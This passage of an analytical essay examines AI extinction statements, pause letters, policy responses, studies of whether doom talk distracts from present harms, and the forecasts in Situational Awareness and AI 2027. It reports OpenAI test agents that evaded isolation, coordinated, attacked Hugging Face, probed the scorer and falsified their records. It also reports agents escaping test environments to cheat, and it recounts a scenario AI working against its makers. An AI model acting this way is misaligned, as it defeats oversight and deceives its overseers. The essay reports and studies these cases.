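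The sentence does not explain how AI might cause extinction, propose a remedy, name anyone responsible or set a deadline. Hendrycks must have left out the mechanisms on purpose, because in the same week he emailed CBS a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including bioweapons made with AI's help (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*).

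Hendrycks's aim was modest. The statement came with a preamble more than twice its length, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that the Center hoped to "open up discussion". Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. It could do this without proposing remedies, since a researcher who thought she was the only worried person at her lab could now see that her chief executive had signed.

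But signing the statement also committed nobody to anything. Altman could sign it and go on training the next model, and anyone who accepts the build-it-first argument would see no contradiction.

The signatories were a very mixed group. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed as heads of the three leading labs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Kurzweil signed, although he expects AI to let people live forever. So did Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign a longer letter two months earlier, as Worley remarked in *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). People who thought extinction unlikely but worth preventing could sign the same statement.

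Despite the word "extinction", the sentence scores low on the six marks. It has a total stake and, since extinction is final, arguably a turning point. It has no date, opposing camps, chosen agent or promised world. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also makes it less apocalyptic, because it puts AI among dangers that governments already have to manage.

### Letters that asked for more

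The letter Yudkowsky declined to sign was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. Musk signed it around the time he launched xAI. Its signers called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They also wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

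The pause letter comes much closer to eschatological framing than the 2023 statement does, although it never uses the word "extinction". It warns of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and of losing control of civilisation. It says the time to limit AI's growth "is now", places "unelected tech leaders" on the wrong side, and promises a long "AI summer" if society pauses.

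The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for more than the statement did, which also made agreement harder. The institute conceded that not all signers agreed with the letter completely (Future of Life Institute, 2023). It also had to remove names that pranksters had added.

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The statement mentions extinction only in a paragraph of context, at the end of a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio as signatories alongside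 Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Even a text with a clear demand left room for interpretation. Russell, who signed all three, described the proposed prohibition as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. By contrast, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo and 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark counted everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race.

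A fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. In it, more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

| Text | Demand | Time limit | Lab figures who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
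| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs stop training systems beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, a few DeepMind researchers |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | None | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence | Until scientists and the public agree | Mostaque, researchers at several labs |
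| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help in building the means to slow down | None | Amodei, Pachocki, Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind |

The heads of the three leading labs signed the statement that required nothing of their companies and did not sign the two that would have stopped their main project. Self-interest explains this well, but there is also a more charitable explanation. A lab chief who believes that pausing alone only helps rivals can honestly refuse a pause and still ask governments to arrange a joint one. Amodei called a halt "fundamentally untenable" in January 2026 and signed *Pacing the Frontier* six months later, which is consistent if he objects to stopping outright but not to a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed that letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to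 Pace*.

### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Politicians noticed the 2023 statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. These two cases show that the statement influenced at least what leaders said.

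The British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on assessing such risks in public, notes that extinction had by then come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but doesn't mention extinction or the statement.

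It is much less clear whether the sentence helped bring about the summit. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier in May, and Altman had told a Senate committee that AI could "go quite wrong". Officials were therefore hearing the same worries from the same people before the sentence was public, and ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Without a memo or a minister's recollection showing that the sentence changed a decision, its publication in May, before the November summit, is only weak evidence of influence.

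Britain also set up a public body in 2023 to test advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute, whose influence on later policy is easier to trace. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his concern to conversations with the institute and with lab leaders. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman. All three had signed the 2023 statement.

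The institute's advice was more careful than its use in a speech might suggest. Burnham read out its statement that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that the institute believes this but is not certain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

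Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

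His announcement does not use the word "extinction" or refer to the 2023 statement. It is urgent and describes a turning point, but it warns of "significant harm" and proposes specific remedies. It differs in both respects from the 2023 statement, which warns of extinction without proposing a remedy.

The statement also can't explain the timing of Burnham's concern. In summer 2026, three years after the statement appeared, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. By November, Burnham was citing AI that might soon improve itself without human direction, and a cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry that he said AI tools had enabled. Recent events are the more likely cause. The statement may have contributed indirectly, by making the subject respectable enough for an institute to exist, but that is a guess.

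Funding is another measure of a "global priority". The American counterpart to Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics objected within days that the warnings would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the same objection, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

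Natasha Lennard (2026) renewed the objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in September after Altman, Amodei and Musk had all urged a slowdown. She leaves open whether the executives are sincere or, as others charge, trying to attract investment. She argues that, whatever they believe, such talk gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to do. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

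She sensibly leaves motives aside, so nobody can rebut her by proving that Amodei is frightened. Her evidence about timing is weaker. OpenAI had released a much more capable model that month, and its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, so the executives had other reasons to speak up. The growing opposition she describes also counts against her case, because people turned against data centres and classroom AI during three years of widely reported extinction warnings. The warnings may have delayed that opposition, but they did not prevent it.

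Lennard also finds "theological overtones" in the story that the 2023 statement contributed to, in which an approaching threshold leads to destruction or salvation. People do tell this story, but the statement itself mentions neither a threshold nor salvation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

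They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

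The next table gives the effect of the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and likelihood and impact from 1 to 10. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

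| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Capability, immediate harms | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate harms | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In the first study, the headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7 percent of the scale's range. On a 10-point version of the question in the third study, the effect was no longer significant after the correction. These results are still some of the best evidence that such texts raise concern at all, but they don't isolate the effect of apocalyptic wording, because the headlines varied in subject as well as wording.

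Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction. The larger third study did not reproduce this. Its estimate was +0.11 (uncorrected p = 0.45), which implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

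Hoes was cautious about this finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. One reason for caution is that a participant can give both kinds of harm a 9, while a Senate committee that spends its morning on extinction cannot use that time for present harms. Editors have limited front-page space and foundations have fixed budgets, and Lennard's complaint is mostly about people in such positions. The experiments also measured opinions just after participants saw a few headlines, not after years of them.

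Testing whether the objection holds for legislators and journalists would require different data. Researchers could count hearings, articles and grants on bias or surveillance before and after May 2023, and compare those counts with the counts for a subject that the extinction debate did not touch. If attention to AI as a whole grew, present harms might have received more attention even as their share of it fell.

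Warnings of extinction also seem to hold the public's attention poorly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns and policy, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the warnings don't relate to their own lives. Lost jobs and damage to mental health raise more concern. If this argument is right, the 22-word statement suited the experts it was written for better than the public, and such warnings are unlikely to take up all of the public's attention, since people would rather not think about them.

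### The objection that there is no evidence

A different criticism is that the danger is imaginary. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the case for extinction risk depends on three things nobody has observed: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with its own strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that engineers can't fix. He separates AI's observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, which his table marks "None observed". He thinks sixty years without such observations should make people more sceptical.

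Failing to see signs of a danger is evidence against it only if you should have seen them by now. Suppose someone thinks the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and that, if it were real, there would have been a 10 percent chance of seeing signs of it by late 2025. Seeing none lowers the probability that it is real to about 9 percent. If the chance of seeing signs of a real danger were 90 percent instead, seeing none would lower that probability to about 1 percent. El Louadi needs something like the second assumption but does not argue for it. For most of those sixty years computers could not hold a conversation, so their failure to scheme is very little evidence against the danger.

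Omaar, in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, compares the fear of AI with the earlier fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had a good answer to that fear, because cosmic rays with more energy than the accelerator produces have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable record for machines smarter than people.

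Part of El Louadi's list went out of date in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems. Some of the problems were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

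The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of what it removed was important to the conclusions. The Decoder reports other incidents of this kind, in which Anthropic's agents escaped their test environments to cheat. It adds that METR had documented dozens more cases across the major companies.

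This makes it hard to argue that AI shows no strategic awareness of its own. The agents predicted how people would judge them, planned around that prediction together and tried to hide the evidence. It supports the other two items much less, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to redesign themselves or kill anyone. They were also not especially shrewd, since they went to enormous trouble to defeat a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. Someone who expects AI to keep causing serious but manageable accidents could have predicted all of this.

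The break-in led OpenAI to pause parts of its development of new frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By contrast, the pause letter of March 2023 gathered 27,565 signatures within six weeks, but none of the leading labs stopped.

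## Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and the race with China

The 2023 extinction statement gave no date for the AI its signatories feared, but two longer texts from the following years did. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superintelligence follows AGI within that same year. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI. Both expected the United States and China to race, but they came to recommend nearly opposite responses.

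### Counting by factors of ten

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that, by his account, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company considered this a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, so he stood to gain if readers believed him.

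Aschenbrenner bases his case for AGI by 2027 on an extrapolation from recent progress. GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, he writes, and GPT-4, four years later, had those of a smart high-school student. Over that time, the computing power used for training roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms had the effect of roughly tripling it again. Together that is about a tenfold increase a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He adds gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. If the next four years bring a similar increase, he expects a similar jump in ability, which would take AI from the level of a high-school student to AGI by 2027.

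After that, he expects hundreds of millions of copies to take over AI research and do a decade's worth of work on algorithms in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

The growth in computing power is the best-supported part of the argument. The comparison with schoolchildren is much looser, because GPT-4 knew more facts than any student but was worse than most at finishing a long project. The second step also depends on the extra researchers being useful. Experiments require chips as well as ideas, so a hundred million copies sharing the same chips would not do a hundred million times the work.

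Aschenbrenner thinks only a few hundred people, mainly lab staff and others in San Francisco, understand what is coming, and writes that "peculiar forces of fate" put him among them. He expects the US government to run some form of AGI project, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He thinks the US will be lucky if it ends up in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party rather than an all-out war.

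### A scenario with two endings

Kokotajlo and his four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, first describing events up to mid-2025, then asking what would follow until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because a scenario he wrote in 2021 had predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

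AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. It measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier", where 1.5 means that a week of work on algorithms with AI's help achieves as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By the middle of that year it reaches 10, and it then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. China's leaders "wake up" in mid-2026, start to nationalise AI research and plan to steal OpenBrain's model.

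AI 2027 splits into two endings when a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that researchers suspect of working against them. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China, and AI eventually kills everyone and spreads into space. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches to systems that people can monitor better, and life becomes "unimaginably amazing in almost every way", but a small group ends up with enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, summarise the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

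*AI 2027*'s authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. The second ending reads like a later addition. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

A story as detailed as *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true as written. If a plot has twenty turns and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole plot is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, accepts this. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is improbable.

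Readers may not make the same allowance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others to estimate the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

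### Where the six marks stop helping

*Situational Awareness* has five of the six marks of eschatological framing. Aschenbrenner predicts a turning point, an intelligence explosion that lasts a year or less, and expects it soon. He writes that "the free world's very survival" depends on it. He sets the free world against the authoritarian powers and claims that a few hundred people see what is coming, comparing them to the physicists Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. The sixth mark, a promised world, is missing because he says little about life afterwards.

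*AI 2027* also describes an imminent, final turning point with everything at stake, and one of its endings includes a promised world. But it does little to divide the world into opposing camps or to present anyone as chosen. The American and Chinese governments compete, but the main threat to both is an AI that neither controls, and the committee members are the people who happened to be in charge.

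Both texts therefore have the marks of prophecy, but so would almost any plain forecast of superintelligence by 2027. The marks don't distinguish a prophecy from a guess whose author is willing to have it scored for accuracy. The two endings of AI 2027 don't settle whether it is prophecy either, because conditional prophecy is an old form. Jonah announced that Nineveh would be overthrown in forty days, but its people repented and the city survived.

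*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction" in which the intelligence explosion continues "inexorably". "Inexorably" is partly fair, because superintelligence arrives in both endings and readers never see a world in which people decide not to build it. A sequel published in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes closer to showing one. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

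El Louadi is less fair when he writes that the authors assert superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. They called their scenario one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

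### The record to December 2026

Most of the dates in Aschenbrenner's predictions have not yet passed. He predicted that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they now do in a great deal of computer work. His prediction of AGI by 2027 has a year left, and his prediction of The Project, a government AGI program, has two.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their numerical predictions in *AI 2027* with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

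| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and could have been generous, but they chose the less flattering way to average the results. They averaged over categories, whereas averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 percent or a median of 84 percent. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared. Their judgement that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is more subjective, because they decided what counted as a match.

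The forecast most important to the plot of *AI 2027* is that AI would speed up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own. This is not far from the scenario's January 2027, when every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs.

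The method has an obvious weakness in that Claude assesses its own role. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. If these assessments overstate Claude's role, the 26 percent figure is too high. This bias would less easily explain the rise since February, unless it also grew.

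METR followed in November with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with some 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

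This evidence bears directly on El Louadi's complaint that nobody has observed AI that keeps improving itself. People still supervise the work, so AI isn't improving itself on its own, but it is now helping to build its successors at a measurable rate.

### How the dates moved

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their predictions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave their new dates as the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The headline obscured a disagreement between the forecasters, since Lifland expected full coding automation in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo expected it in 2029.

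The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, then brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The largest change came five days after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The term means that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent,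 which gives Aschenbrenner's date for AGI roughly even odds.

They inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. A result like that should change a forecaster's views substantially. For example, a forecaster might be 90 percent confident in a model that gives an event a 4 percent chance, and 10 percent confident in a faster model that gives it 40 percent. Once the event happens, the odds of the first model against the faster one are 0.9 × 4 to 0.1 × 40, or 3.6 to 4, so the faster model is now slightly more likely to be right.

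The update depends heavily on one contested number, though. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A rough check with the scenario's own figures gives a smaller lead. *AI 2027* assumes that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and computing power for the rest. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve 2.4 times as fast to give an overall speed-up of 1.7, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 2.4 = 1.7. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic speed-up rises from 2 to 3 around January 2027, so 2.4 would put reality a month or two ahead.

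With METR's lower figure of 1.4, and AI credited with 80 percent of the extra 0.4, the overall speed-up from AI is 1.32 and the multiplier is about 1.6, barely above what OpenBrain had in early 2026. The world is therefore either ahead of the scenario or more than half a year behind it, depending on which models are included. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

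Others read the assessment similarly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

### When prophecy fails

A group that names a year for the end, postpones it and then brings it forward again invites comparison with the one described in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, an American who believed she received messages from other worlds, predicted a great flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Neither the flood nor the saucers came, and according to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts.

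Festinger used his theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why believers may promote a prophecy more after it fails. Someone who has given up a job and a reputation for a belief finds it painful to admit the mistake, and each new convert makes the belief feel more secure. If the theory holds for AI forecasters, each missed date should make them promote their beliefs more.

The case behind the theory has since been discredited. Festinger's papers became available in early 2025, and Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used them to argue that nearly the reverse of what the original study reported took place. Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to convert people stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the people they were studying. Riecken quickly gained high status among the believers, who called him "Brother Henry", and in Bunk, a digest of writing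 on American history, Kelly describes evidence that the researchers briefly broke into Martin's house. Later studies of other groups, including one of a Pentecostal sect by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962), generally failed to reproduce the finding.

The best-known evidence that failed prophecy strengthens believers is therefore poor. Still, some believers do persist. William Miller had expected Christ to return in 1844, and some of his followers decided that he had the right date but had mistaken the event. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group.

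The Adventists kept Miller's date by deciding that it marked an event in heaven, which nobody could check. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, instead left their original predictions as they were and counted the misses. They moved their dates later when progress was slow and earlier when it was fast, and when their model failed in November they listed possible reasons. They also disclosed that they had given the actual outcome less than a 4 percent chance, an admission that people protecting a belief don't usually make.

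But constant revision can also protect a belief. If a slow year produces a later date and a fast year an earlier one, no year counts against the idea that superintelligence is coming soon and may kill everyone. The grading exercise tests how fast AI improves, but not whether a system like Agent-4 would turn on its makers, which the race ending depends on. The authors could partly address this by saying in advance what would change their minds, such as a year in which AI leads most research at a lab and the lab's models still improve no faster than they did in 2024.

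### Did the talk create the race?

The clearest error in AI 2027 so far concerns China. By August 2026 its authors had conceded that China did not yet seem to have reached the point where it "wakes up", although they had been roughly right that China's best models were a few months behind.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, had already argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation harder and discourages careful discussion of safety. It can also start a race. If officials in one country announce that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the world, officials in a second country may hear a threat and fund their own programme, which the first country then cites as proof that the race was real. Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).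 He argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build it, and that American insistence otherwise could prompt China to start.

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which closely resembles The Project. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme, as one would expect from Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. However, nobody has shown that the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner, and Americans readily make comparisons to the Manhattan Project, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk.

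Companies had their own reasons to talk this way. A firm that persuades officials it is in a race has an argument against any rule that would slow it down, whether or not the race is real. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the race narrative through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. One of its examples is an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

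A warning about the AI race can also encourage it. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he worried that China would not. The committee in the scenario's race ending reasons the same way, with disastrous results. Vance's answer doesn't prove that the scenario gave him this idea, and he probably held it already.

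A good reply to all this is that the rivalry had other causes. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and well before either text. Both countries' armed forces want AI for ordinary military reasons. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, and politicians who wanted that did not need Aschenbrenner to persuade them to hurry.

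These facts are strong evidence against the idea that race talk created the rivalry, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it changed what the two countries thought they were competing for. Export controls are compatible with a long contest over chips and markets, which a country can lose one year and resume the next. But if the winner of a race to AGI rules permanently, as Aschenbrenner suggests, stopping to check for danger looks like surrender. The commission's wording is evidence that this view of the race had reached official advice by 2024, though advice alone does not commit a government to spending money.

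### The same fear as a reason to stop

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues called for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November, when their forecast was again for 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it. One reason they gave for the urgency was that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Aschenbrenner had also warned of Chinese theft, but had concluded that America should lock down its labs and win the race.

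The two governments also began to talk about restraint. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while in the Chinese account the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

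The same month, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is much like MIRI's, and it suggests that Chinese leaders have not simply absorbed the American story of a race for dominance. If they had, one would expect a party journal to demand faster progress.

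The essay may not describe what China's leaders believe, and a joint slowdown would suit the country that is behind. In *AI 2027*, China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, so it would give up less by stopping than the United States would. An American official could reasonably suspect China's motive and still want the deal, if inspectors could check whether China was complying.

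## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the movement to stop AI

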